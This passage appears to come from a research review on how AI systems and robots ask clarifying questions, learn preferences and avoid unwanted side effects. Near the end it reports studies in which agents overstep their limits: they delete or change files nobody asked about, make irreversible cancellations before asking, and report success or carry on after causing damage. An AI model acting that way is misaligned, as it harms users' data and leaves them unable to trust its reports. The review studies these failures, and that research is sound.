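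BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the answerer came from different model families. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on the questioner predicting its own habits. But a language model playing a profile written by another language model is very different from a person. The instructions to o3 listed genres, narrative styles, themes, tones, eras and emotional experiences, which a model is also likely to ask about, so the test contained few unusual needs for the questions to miss.

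A written profile has an advantage over a fixed set of weights, because a model can use the profile to predict answers about things the profile never mentions. A profile of someone who loves slow historical epics suggests that the person doesn't mind long films. If another profile in the pool suggests the opposite, a question about length has positive information gain even though neither profile mentions length.

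This doesn't help with a need that is unrelated to taste. A viewer with photosensitive epilepsy may have to avoid films with flashing lights. If all five profiles give a 2% chance that the person has this need, asking about it gains 0 bits. For films, the model proposes questions from the conversation alone, because questions written to split the pool worked less well with complex, overlapping profiles. So it might propose a question about flashing lights, but the question would still score 0 and be rejected.

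The fixed options make it hard for the viewer to raise a concern that isn't listed. Suppose the system asks what most often puts them off a film and offers violence, a slow pace, subtitles, sentimentality or none of the above. If the viewer picks "none of the above" and every profile in the pool gave that answer a probability below 0.2, the filter removes all the profiles and the model has to write new ones. This is a useful sign that the profiles missed something, but the new ones are based on an answer that only rules out the four listed reasons.

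The system needs fixed options because it calculates information gain from the probability of each possible answer. A model can supply these probabilities for five lettered options but not for everything a person might type. But the step that writes new candidates reads the conversation as text, so a typed remark about flashing lights could shape the next pool. The dinner assistant, by contrast, could not use a remark about noise. Allowing remarks alongside the options looks like an easy improvement, although the film test did not include it.

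A second experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues provides some evidence that freer answers help. The candidates were programs and the questions were tests. The system either proposed a result for the user to confirm or reject, or gave an input and asked what the program should return. Asking what the program should return generally led to more accurate programs.

An example based on their request for a function that finds an item in a list shows why. Suppose half of the sampled programs return "true" when the item is present and the other half return its first position, but the user wants every position. If the system asks whether the result should be "true", the user says no, and the programs that return the first position remain. If it asks what the function should return when the item appears first and third, the user gives both positions. Every program in the pool fails that test, and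 the model can use the answer to write new programs. The system still has to choose an input on which its programs differ. If they all handle an empty list the same way, a test with an empty list scores 0, even if the user wants something different.

### Newer models and trained questioners

Current models may not need an external procedure for using the pool of hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM for the animal game and ran it with three reasoning models from 2026. They compared it with a single prompt that told the model to carry out the whole procedure in its own reasoning. The prompt matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes did better.

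However, the prompt still limits the model to a pool of candidate animals. The model must list up to 10 that still fit, propose up to 10 questions and choose between them by expected information gain. The prompt rules out "other animals beyond those originally generated". A reasoning model may write a better list, but it still scores each question against at most 10 animals.

Reasoning models can also rule out the correct hypothesis too early. In another test by Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out which of four fictional proteins fitted some measurements. When told to reason without simulation, it gave two of the proteins a probability of exactly zero, although the correct probabilities were about 16% and 26%. When it could run code, its estimates were close to correct for all four.

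A model can be trained to ask informative questions without sampling a pool of hypotheses when it is in use. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model during training for questions with a high expected information gain, computed from a sampled and filtered pool of 15 hypotheses. In 20 Questions, this more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both trained models ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM. With the larger model, the researchers' own version of BED-LLM beat the trained model on plants but did worse than the untrained model on animals.

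A question about something absent from the pool earns no information reward, so training could teach the model not to ask such questions. A separate reward partly offsets this by giving the model 5 points for naming the real target, whether or not it was in the pool, and subtracting 1 for any other question. A question that gets too little information reward because of a gap in the pool can therefore still be rewarded if it leads to a correct guess within the next two turns. But the 1,000 training targets each had to be recognisable to a general adult audience, so the model got little practice at finding unusual ones.

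## A robot that asks about poorly taught features

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues propose a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for the coffee-carrying robot that cannot tell whether its teacher is indifferent to the laptop or was distracted. ASQ works out which features the teacher probably neglected, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

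### Finding the neglected feature

People who try to control a feature tend to keep it steady across demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, the person demonstrating probably wasn't paying attention to it, though they may still care about it.

Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 25, 40 and 55 cm in four demonstrations. The variance is 375 cm², which is hard to interpret on its own because features have different units and some vary a lot even when people attend to them. ASQ therefore compares it with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who control the feature and one for demonstrators who ignore it. To build them, Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for every combination of features. Four features give 16 combinations, eight of which include the laptop. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each simulated demonstrator and recorded how much each feature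 varied.

Suppose a variance of 375 is eight times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who controls the distance to it. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected the laptop is 8/9, or 89%. ASQ makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. It treats the features' variances as independent, which is a simplification because a detour around a person also changes the distance to the laptop.

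The robot then puts the feature's name into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It interprets them with the formula

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + β_dw_dφ_d)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight, as before, φᵢ is its total along the path, and βᵢ is how closely the person attended to it. For the original demonstrations, ASQ sets β low for the laptop and high for everything else. For the new ones, it does the reverse. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and the robot should not conclude that tilting is fine.

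Merker and colleagues point out that a feature can also be poorly taught because it hardly changes during training, for example if the laptop always sits in a far corner. Its variance would then be low whether or not the person cared about it, so the variance test would provide little evidence either way.

### Four features, then eight

The first simulations used a robot arm carrying a coffee cup and four features that all mattered: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot named. The robot's score was the true reward of the 20 paths its learned reward function ranked highest.

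ASQ did better than asking about randomly chosen features and came close to a version that was told which features the demonstrator had ignored. The advantage held for all six pairs of neglected features, although its size varied. Height above the table was unusual because paths that did well on the other three features often stayed low anyway, which let the robot score well before it asked anything.

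The researchers then added four distractors, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A feature that nobody cares about also varies widely, so without a filter the robot would waste questions on the distractors. The number of possible sets also doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four to 256 with eight. Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which features were relevant and ran the variance test only on those. ASQ still matched or beat the random methods in every case. But the simulated person gave all four distractors a weight of zero, so the experiment could not test whether the filter would remove an added feature that mattered.

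### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand, each under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how the learned reward function changed, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths.

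| Condition | Average change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot first | −0.016 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

Only the explanations led to an improvement, and it was small. The study also made the problem easier than it would be in a home. The researchers told participants all four objectives and repeated them before each condition, and the explanation always named the right feature. No participant had a fifth concern or was supposed to be indifferent to that feature. So the result concerns people who already know what matters and need only a correct reminder of where to focus.

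Much of the benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the reward change in the explanation condition fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When all three conditions used the weighting, their differences were no longer significant. But without guidance from the robot, there is no good reason to apply the weighting, because the person's focus is unknown. The explanation provides that reason, and it did change behaviour. Participants who received it mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

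Naming a feature doesn't tell the person what kind of answer the robot needs. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the arm closer to it than before. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. Laptop distance varied more than twice as much between participants as it did without guidance (standard deviation 0.137 against 0.062). Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the name.

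### The bowl on the table

ASQ requires a list of candidate features in advance, which could come from a designer or, as in the news recommender, from a language model. Suppose the user keeps their grandmother's bowl on the table and wants the robot's arm to stay well away from it. The original list of four features doesn't include the bowl, so the robot computes no variance for it and can't name it in its question.

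The lack of a bowl feature can even look like a problem with the laptop feature. When the bowl is near the laptop, the user keeps far from both, and when it is elsewhere, the user passes close to the laptop. The distance to the laptop therefore varies widely, so ASQ may ask about the laptop. The user then demonstrates how to handle the laptop, and the robot gives those demonstrations extra weight on the wrong feature. To detect the mistake, the robot would need a different signal, such as situational confidence, which estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what the user did.

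The bowl is one of the eight listed features, but the filter is likely to exclude it. GPT-5.2 receives the task description and the list, and judges each feature separately. It is prompted to decide whether a "typical human" would consider the feature necessary. It should answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and no if the effect is unclear. Each of these instructions makes the filter more likely to exclude a feature that matters only to an unusual user. A typical person doesn't mind if a robot passes close to a bowl, and the task description doesn't mention whose bowl it is.

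Once the filter has removed the bowl, ASQ does not run the variance test on it. The user may have passed the bowl at very different distances while concentrating on the cup, which is exactly the pattern ASQ tests for, but the robot will not ask about it because the filter has made this poorly taught feature a missing one.

A measure of the filter's accuracy could easily hide this. If one user in fifty cares about the bowl, a filter that always removes it is right for 98% of users but fails everyone who needed to be asked about it. Merker and colleagues propose that a later system could name its uncertain features and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations. That would help users who care about the bowl only if the robot asked before filtering or also listed the features it had removed. Checking a list of four removed features would take a few seconds, but a list of four hundred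 would bring back the overload the filter is meant to prevent.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking a person for new demonstrations makes them repeat a task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October 2026 follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu instead have the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers.

The robot chooses each pair of movements by expected information gain, as OPEN does. If it took its starting belief straight from the demonstrations, it could start with a confident but wrong weight for the laptop and have to use its first questions to correct it. The follow-up therefore keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations only for features the person attended to. For poorly taught features, it discards the old estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible. For features the language model labels irrelevant,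 it assumes a weight near 0. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so the highest-scoring pairs contain movements that differ in those features.

The researchers tested this in 20 simulated cases, covering two scenes and every choice of one or two neglected features. The edited belief led to a reward 13.0% higher than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons, in a case where the arm was carrying a pointed utensil near a stove and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. However, if the robot wrongly decides that a feature was poorly taught, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again.

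Another 12 people answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. The edited belief and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. As before, participants knew all four objectives, and the researchers gave the robot the correct classification of the features. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons with explanations at 3.8 out of 100, while people in the earlier study rated guiding the arm by hand at 31.7.

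The explanations have a drawback. If people judge two movements only by distance to the laptop, the robot can't learn from their answers how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the version with explanations improved quickly, then got worse with more comparisons. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

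The follow-up also softens the filter. It asks GPT-5.2 about each feature ten times and, if most answers are that the feature is irrelevant, pulls its weight towards 0 instead of deleting it. The pull is proportional to the share of those answers, so six out of ten produce 60% of the pull that ten would. Because the feature is not deleted, a user who keeps choosing the movement further from the bowl can gradually teach the robot that this distance matters. But the ten answers come from the same prompt about a typical person, so their agreement measures the model's consistency and gives no information about this particular user.

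Adding explanations removes even this way of learning about the bowl, because the robot then assumes that the person ignores every feature except the named ones. A question comparing two movements that differ only in their distance from the bowl would have an expected information gain of exactly 0.

### Marking which parts of the state matter

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar filter to raw measurements. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a reward function from behaviour. The robot describes its surroundings with 19 numbers: 12 for the position and rotation of its hand, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the height of the table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of the 19 matter, and these marks form a mask.

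Masked IRL adds random noise to each unmarked number during training and penalises the reward function if its output changes. The robot learns to rely less on those numbers, but strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty. If every unmarked number were set to 0, the robot could never learn from something relevant that GPT-4o had left out.

When GPT-4o supplied the masks, setting numbers to 0 worked poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, but the penalty remained reliable. Masked IRL performed up to 15% better than an earlier method that used instructions without masks, while using up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

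The quality of the masks depended on the wording of the instruction. In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Perfect recall for clear instructions is encouraging, but those instructions named everything the simulated person cared about, so the score doesn't show what happens when the person leaves a need unsaid. The 19 numbers also don't include the position of a bowl, so no mask could make the robot avoid one.

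Masked IRL resolves ambiguous instructions without asking the person. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what "Stay away" refers to. Its proposed readings included the right one 76.4% of the time. It proposed only 1.12 readings per instruction on average, so when it was wrong, the robot usually trained on a single mistaken reading. With ASQ, the person would at least have heard the word "laptop" and had a chance to object.

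### Getting a deleted feature back

A change in the person's behaviour can reveal that a filter has removed too much. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot told to throw away a can. An earlier filter keeps only what the instruction seems to require, so it drops a drill and a laptop from the scene. The paper's system looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the filtered scenes are identical but the person moved differently. If someone walks straight over a shirt but around a drill, GPT-4 proposes preferences that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. After seeing only the drill, a physical robot also avoided a laptop.

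The system asks the person when the probabilities are spread over several explanations, so it doesn't ask when it is confident in a wrong one. In a study with 12 people, using their own stated preferences worked better than using the model's best guess. The paper also warns that text from the internet does not represent people's preferences worldwide. The bowl's owner would also have to avoid it clearly enough for the difference to show, which someone too busy with the cup would not do.

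*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds up a list of features instead of cutting one down. GPT-4o compares a demonstration with the robot's best attempt, identifies the one feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to measure it. When the missing feature was distance to the laptop and the laptop had moved since training, the method scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.54 when the model listed all its features at once. The method works only when the assumptions built into the model match what the person wants. If a detour avoids both a bowl and a laptop, the model will probably pick the laptop, even if the person cared only about the bowl.

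In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a spoken-style correction can settle such cases by adding, broadening or removing a feature. In simulated grid worlds, a system that could only remove features from a long list scored 1.00 when the task needed only removal but 0.43 when it also needed an addition, while the full system scored 1.00 on both. The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and its own example shows how. When the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system adds the laptop, extends the feature to all electronics and drops the bowl as irrelevant. An owner who cared about the bowl would have to see the arm pass too close to it and correct the robot again.

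## Asking which side effects are allowed

Once the filter had removed the grandmother's bowl, nothing stopped the coffee-carrying robot from passing close to it. A planner can instead leave everything alone by default until someone gives permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner that asks the user which side effects, meaning changes beyond the one the user requested, are acceptable.

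### Free, locked and unknown

The planner describes the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sorts them into three groups. It may change the free features, such as its own location, but must not change the locked ones. For the rest, it is unknown whether change is allowed, and the planner treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

Suppose a household robot has to take a basket of laundry to the washing machine. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a pale rug, move a pile of papers, open the study door or shift a lamp.

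| Route | Unknown features it changes | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the rug, moving the papers | Rug, papers | 4 |
| Over the rug, around the papers | Rug | 6 |
| Through the study | Door | 10 |
| Along the hall | None | 20 |

The robot can take the hall route without asking, so a question is useful only if the answer could allow a faster route.

To find the features worth asking about, the planner first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change. This produces the 4-minute route, which adds the rug and the papers to its list. It then locks combinations of the listed features and plans again. Locking the rug leads to the study route, which adds the door. The planner stops when it has covered every combination and the list no longer grows. It never lists the lamp, because no answer from the user would make moving it worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues prove that this search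 finds every plan that could be best under some set of answers.

### Choosing two features to ask about

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the planner interrupts the user once, with a question about a limited number of features. It chooses them by minimax regret. The regret of a question is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of the best alternative:

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

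Q is the set of features the robot asks about, Q′ is another set of the same size, and C is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change. After the user answers, the best plan has value u(Q, C). That plan may change an unknown feature only if the feature is in both Q and C. The planner picks the Q with the smallest regret.

If the laundry robot can ask about two features, it has three pairs to compare:

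| Asks about | Worst case | Minutes after asking | Minutes with the best other pair | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rug and papers | User allows only the door | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Rug and door | User allows the rug and the papers | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Papers and door | User allows the rug and the papers | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The robot should ask about the rug and the door. A greedy method would ask about the rug and the papers, because the fastest route changes both, but the robot would then have no good alternative if the user wanted the rug kept clean.

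Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. It always found the question with the smallest regret, and it scaled better than an exhaustive search. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The planner's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

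Minimax regret uses no probabilities, so the planner can't overlook a preference just because it is rare. It also needs no measure of how upset the user would be about a stained rug, because the robot won't touch the rug without permission. Failing to ask about a feature on the list wastes time but causes no damage.

The planner needs one plan already known to be safe, like the hall route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) remove that requirement. Their later robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Unlike the earlier planner, it uses the probability that the user will allow each feature. Suppose that in another house both available routes cross a rug, and one also requires moving papers while the other requires opening a door. The user allows the rug with probability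 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Starting with the rug takes 1.7 questions on average, since a "no" rules out both routes. Starting with the papers or the door, which the user is more likely to allow, and asking about the rug only after one of them is allowed takes 2.24.

### A baby asleep off the hall

Both planners depend on a complete list of features. The 2018 paper assumes that the agent "knows the complete MDP model". An MDP (Markov decision process) describes the possible states of the world, the effects of each action and the rewards. The 2020 paper assumes that someone gives the robot its features and that the user understands them.

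Suppose the hall runs past a nursery and the robot's motor wakes the baby. The model has no feature for the baby. The planner checks that no locked or unknown feature ever differs from its starting value during the plan. Along the hall, the rug stays clean, the papers and the lamp stay in place, and the study door stays shut, so the planner classifies the plan as safe.

The robot cannot ask about the baby either, just as the dinner assistant could not ask about noise, because the regret formula covers only combinations of permissions for the rug, papers, door and lamp. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a system stops asking once its maximum regret is acceptably low. Here the regret would be zero after the user had answered for all four features. The most cautious answers make things worse, because if the user says no to everything, the robot goes down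 the hall.

The list doesn't have to name everything the user cares about. If opening the study door would let the cat out, the user can think of the cat when the robot asks about the door and say no, even if the model doesn't represent the cat. But the guarantee requires every unwanted effect to involve changing some feature that is locked or unknown. Waking the baby doesn't meet this condition, because it involves only the robot's location, which the planner counts as free since the robot has to move to fetch the laundry.

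### Learning from complaints

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, start from the premise that no designer can list every side effect. An autonomous car may obey every traffic rule and still splash pedestrians, because its model doesn't represent driving fast through a puddle as a problem. Some effects appear only when a product reaches new users. After a robot vacuum cleaner was released in Asia, one caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea.

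*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that learns the missing penalty for side effects after deployment. The robot collects feedback about side effects, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't encountered, and plans again.

The new plan can avoid side effects only within a "slack", the amount of task performance the robot may give up. If the fastest way to push a box takes 12 minutes and dirties a rug, and the fastest clean way takes 15, the robot will keep the rug clean only if its slack is at least 3 minutes. Zhang and colleagues' planner would not cross the rug without permission, however long the detour. The learning robot crosses it by default, so its designers restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

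They compared several kinds of feedback, each with its own cost:

| Feedback | How the robot learns | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact penalties | A person scores randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact scores |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | Single actions are hard to judge in isolation |
| Corrections | A person watches and steps in at a bad action | Someone has to supervise constantly |
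| Demonstrations | A person performs the task | The robot learns nothing about situations the person doesn't show |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives penalties | Trying them can be unsafe outside a simulator |

The tests used simulated feedback on 15 × 15 grids. In one task, a robot pushed a box across surfaces that carried a penalty of 10, 5 or 0. In the other, a car could splash through puddles, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects every action with a side effect, greatly reduced the harm after 500 samples. Demonstrations sometimes failed to eliminate side effects, no matter how many the robot received.

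Five hundred questions is a lot to ask of a person. Six well-chosen questions could have covered every combination, because the penalty for pushing the box depended only on whether the robot was pushing and which of three surfaces it was on. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a later method that chooses the kind of feedback that should be most informative.

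### When the state leaves out the rug

Learning a penalty still requires features that distinguish the harmful cases. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with features the agent already has. The 2022 paper tests what happens without such features, and learning got worse when the researchers removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's state, and puddles and pedestrians from the car's.

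Suppose a person judges a robot's pushes, half on a rug and half on bare floor, and assigns a penalty of 10 to each push on the rug and 0 to each push on the floor. If the robot does not represent the surface type, it receives contradictory scores for the same action and learns an average penalty of 5 for every push. It then minimises the total penalty by pushing as few times as possible, which may mean going straight across the rug.

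Feedback could help with the baby if the robot learned penalties by location, because it could associate the complaint with the hall. But with no feature for the baby, it would avoid the hall even when the baby was out. So this method can add a missing penalty to features the robot has, but it can't add a missing feature. (Work on blind spots, covered later, looks for places where an agent's features merge situations that need different actions.)

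Feedback also tends to come late. Approval can come before any damage, if the person recognises the problem from a description. A correction requires someone to be watching at the right moment. Complaints come only after the harm, such as a woken baby, and some harms never produce one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed failures is probably higher, since damage that nobody notices rarely gets reported. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases.

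When a robot lacks the necessary features, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose changing its surroundings instead. The robot shows a person samples of its planned movements, and the person covers the rug or moves a vase out of the way. In a box-pushing test where the robot's state included neither object, learning from feedback failed, but a simulated helper who had seen at most five sample paths found a change that prevented the damage. The parent could look at the planned route, notice the nursery and clear another way through the house. This works before any harm occurs, even if the robot doesn't represent the baby, but the parent has to spot the problem in the plan.

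### Whether language-model agents ask first

A language-model agent working on someone's computer usually has no explicit list of free and locked features, so it has to infer what it may change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two that are clearly rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The paper warns against writing the permitted scope into a test's instructions, because an agent can then follow the text without inferring any limits.

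Unrequested changes were common in recent tests. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models carried out 201 office tasks and caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so a user who checks only the result would miss many of these side effects. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks with a trap and no ambiguity. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases.

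These rates don't show whether an agent failed to represent the side effect or represented it and acted anyway. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers some evidence from a condition in which Qwen3.5-27B could make an irreversible cancellation even though a second record also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which it acted, the model mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. In those runs, the model could evidently represent the alternative, and its mistake was to act before asking.

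Other failures involve effects stated in the request itself. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a request escalated from archiving selected items to mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash, now an older model, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and reported success.

Developers can force a question by adding a check outside the model. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve "always" actions, runs "never" actions automatically, and has a language model decide whether to ask about "maybe" actions. Uploading a file always needs approval, so a user who knows that the file is confidential can stop the upload even if the agent does not take confidentiality into account. Scrolling a page never needs approval, so the user would get no chance to object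 if it had an unwanted effect.

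## Measuring what current models ask about and what they miss

An agent that deletes a file without asking may never have considered that the file mattered, or it may have considered this and gone ahead. To distinguish these cases, we need to measure which possibilities the model has available, separately from what it asks. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang and colleagues provide such a measure for factual questions.

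W is the set of correct answers to a question under all its valid readings, and M is the part of W that a particular model can produce. World ambiguity is the size of W, and model ambiguity is the size of M. In the *Jungle Book* example, W contains Holloway and Johansson, but M contains only Johansson if the model knows only the 2016 film.

### Readings a model can reach

Tang and colleagues estimate M with a method called CircleClar, which needs only the model's outputs:

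1. The model lists every answer that could be correct, six separate times. The method pools the lists and merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer. For Holloway, this could be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?"
3. The model answers each clarified question ten times.
4. The method keeps an answer if it is the most frequent reply and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

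The last two steps remove guesses. If the model listed an actor who was in neither film, it probably won't give that name again once the question specifies a year. These steps would not remove a false answer that the model gives consistently.

To test the method, the researchers needed an independent estimate of M. They took AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with reworded versions for each reading, and kept the readings that a model answered correctly at least nine times out of ten. This estimate led to the earlier finding that even the strongest model knew far from all the valid answers.

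Models also fail to list many of the answers they can give. On 100 hand-checked questions, GPT-5.5, now an older model, was asked once for all plausible answers. It listed an average of 68.6% of those it could reliably give once someone specified which reading of the question was meant. CircleClar found 67.6%, and 50 separate answers to the original question found 58.0%. On 1,000 questions from the original dataset, the figures were 61.1%, 61.2% and 52.8%, respectively. BED-LLM and similar methods depend on such lists, so they can miss a possibility that the model would handle well if someone mentioned it.

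Asking a model first how a request could be read may bring up more than asking it for possible answers. An older method called ICE has the model reword the question and then answer each version, and it found 84.8% of GPT-5.5's known answers on the hand-checked questions. The comparison favours ICE somewhat, because the researchers tuned its cut-off for each model and dataset.

For clarifying questions, M is too narrow because it leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer. A model might know that there are two films but not who voiced the snake in 1967, and it could still ask which film the person means.

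Scoring against M is also lenient. The paper counts a model as correct if it abstains when M is empty, answers when M contains one answer, and asks a clarifying question when M contains more than one. If M contains only the answer for the 2016 film, the model is therefore correct to reply "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who has just watched the 1967 one. This is a fair test of how a model uses the information it has, but a model with less information can score well while asking fewer questions.

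The reference answers have gaps too. AmbigQA's annotators missed some valid readings, so Tang and colleagues corrected 96 of the questions by hand and wrote four new ones. They say they still cannot guarantee complete coverage. If a model lists a valid reading that both groups missed, that reading counts as a mistake.

### Knowing and staying silent

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask about ambiguity they can recognise. Their questions also came from AmbigQA. Each model first responded to the questions normally, and another model checked whether each reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. In a separate test, Su and Cardie gave each model a definition of ambiguity and asked it to judge whether each question was ambiguous and list its possible interpretations. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent.

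| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The first column is hard to interpret without the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged fewer questions as ambiguous but separated the two kinds better. Haiku also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more than on the ambiguous ones. So the evidence that these models rarely ask about ambiguity is much stronger than the evidence that they recognize it.

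When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, most models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. If so, an assistant that searches the web before replying may be less likely to detect that a request is ambiguous.

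Even when prompted, the models pointed to two things sharing a name more often than people did, and to ambiguity of scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models are therefore less likely to ask a helpful question when it is unclear how much detail a user wants than when it is unclear which person the user means.

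*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that models recognise a suitable strategy for responding to a user more often than they use it. Models chose a suitable strategy 83.1% of the time when the user's preferences were well established, but only 36.9% of the time when the preferences were uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they could identify the suitable strategy 45 percentage points more often than they used it. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of turns, so the difficulty was in choosing it unprompted.

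Agents that can take actions also tend not to ask. *AgentAbstain* includes five cases built around ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model mentioned the ambiguity to the user in any of the five cases. Claude Opus saved the document, which happened to be harmless, and the paper calls this "safety-by-luck". In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models received a person's plan for a task such as stacking blocks and had to infer goals that the person had not told a robot. None of them asked a question, but this is weaker evidence because the prompts directly requested the goals and so invited an answer.

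Models behave very differently when the prompt spells out the possibilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking of two options is unknown. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the model should choose it, but if the best apartment depends on the ranking, it should ask. If no option meets the requirements, the model should propose relaxing one of them.

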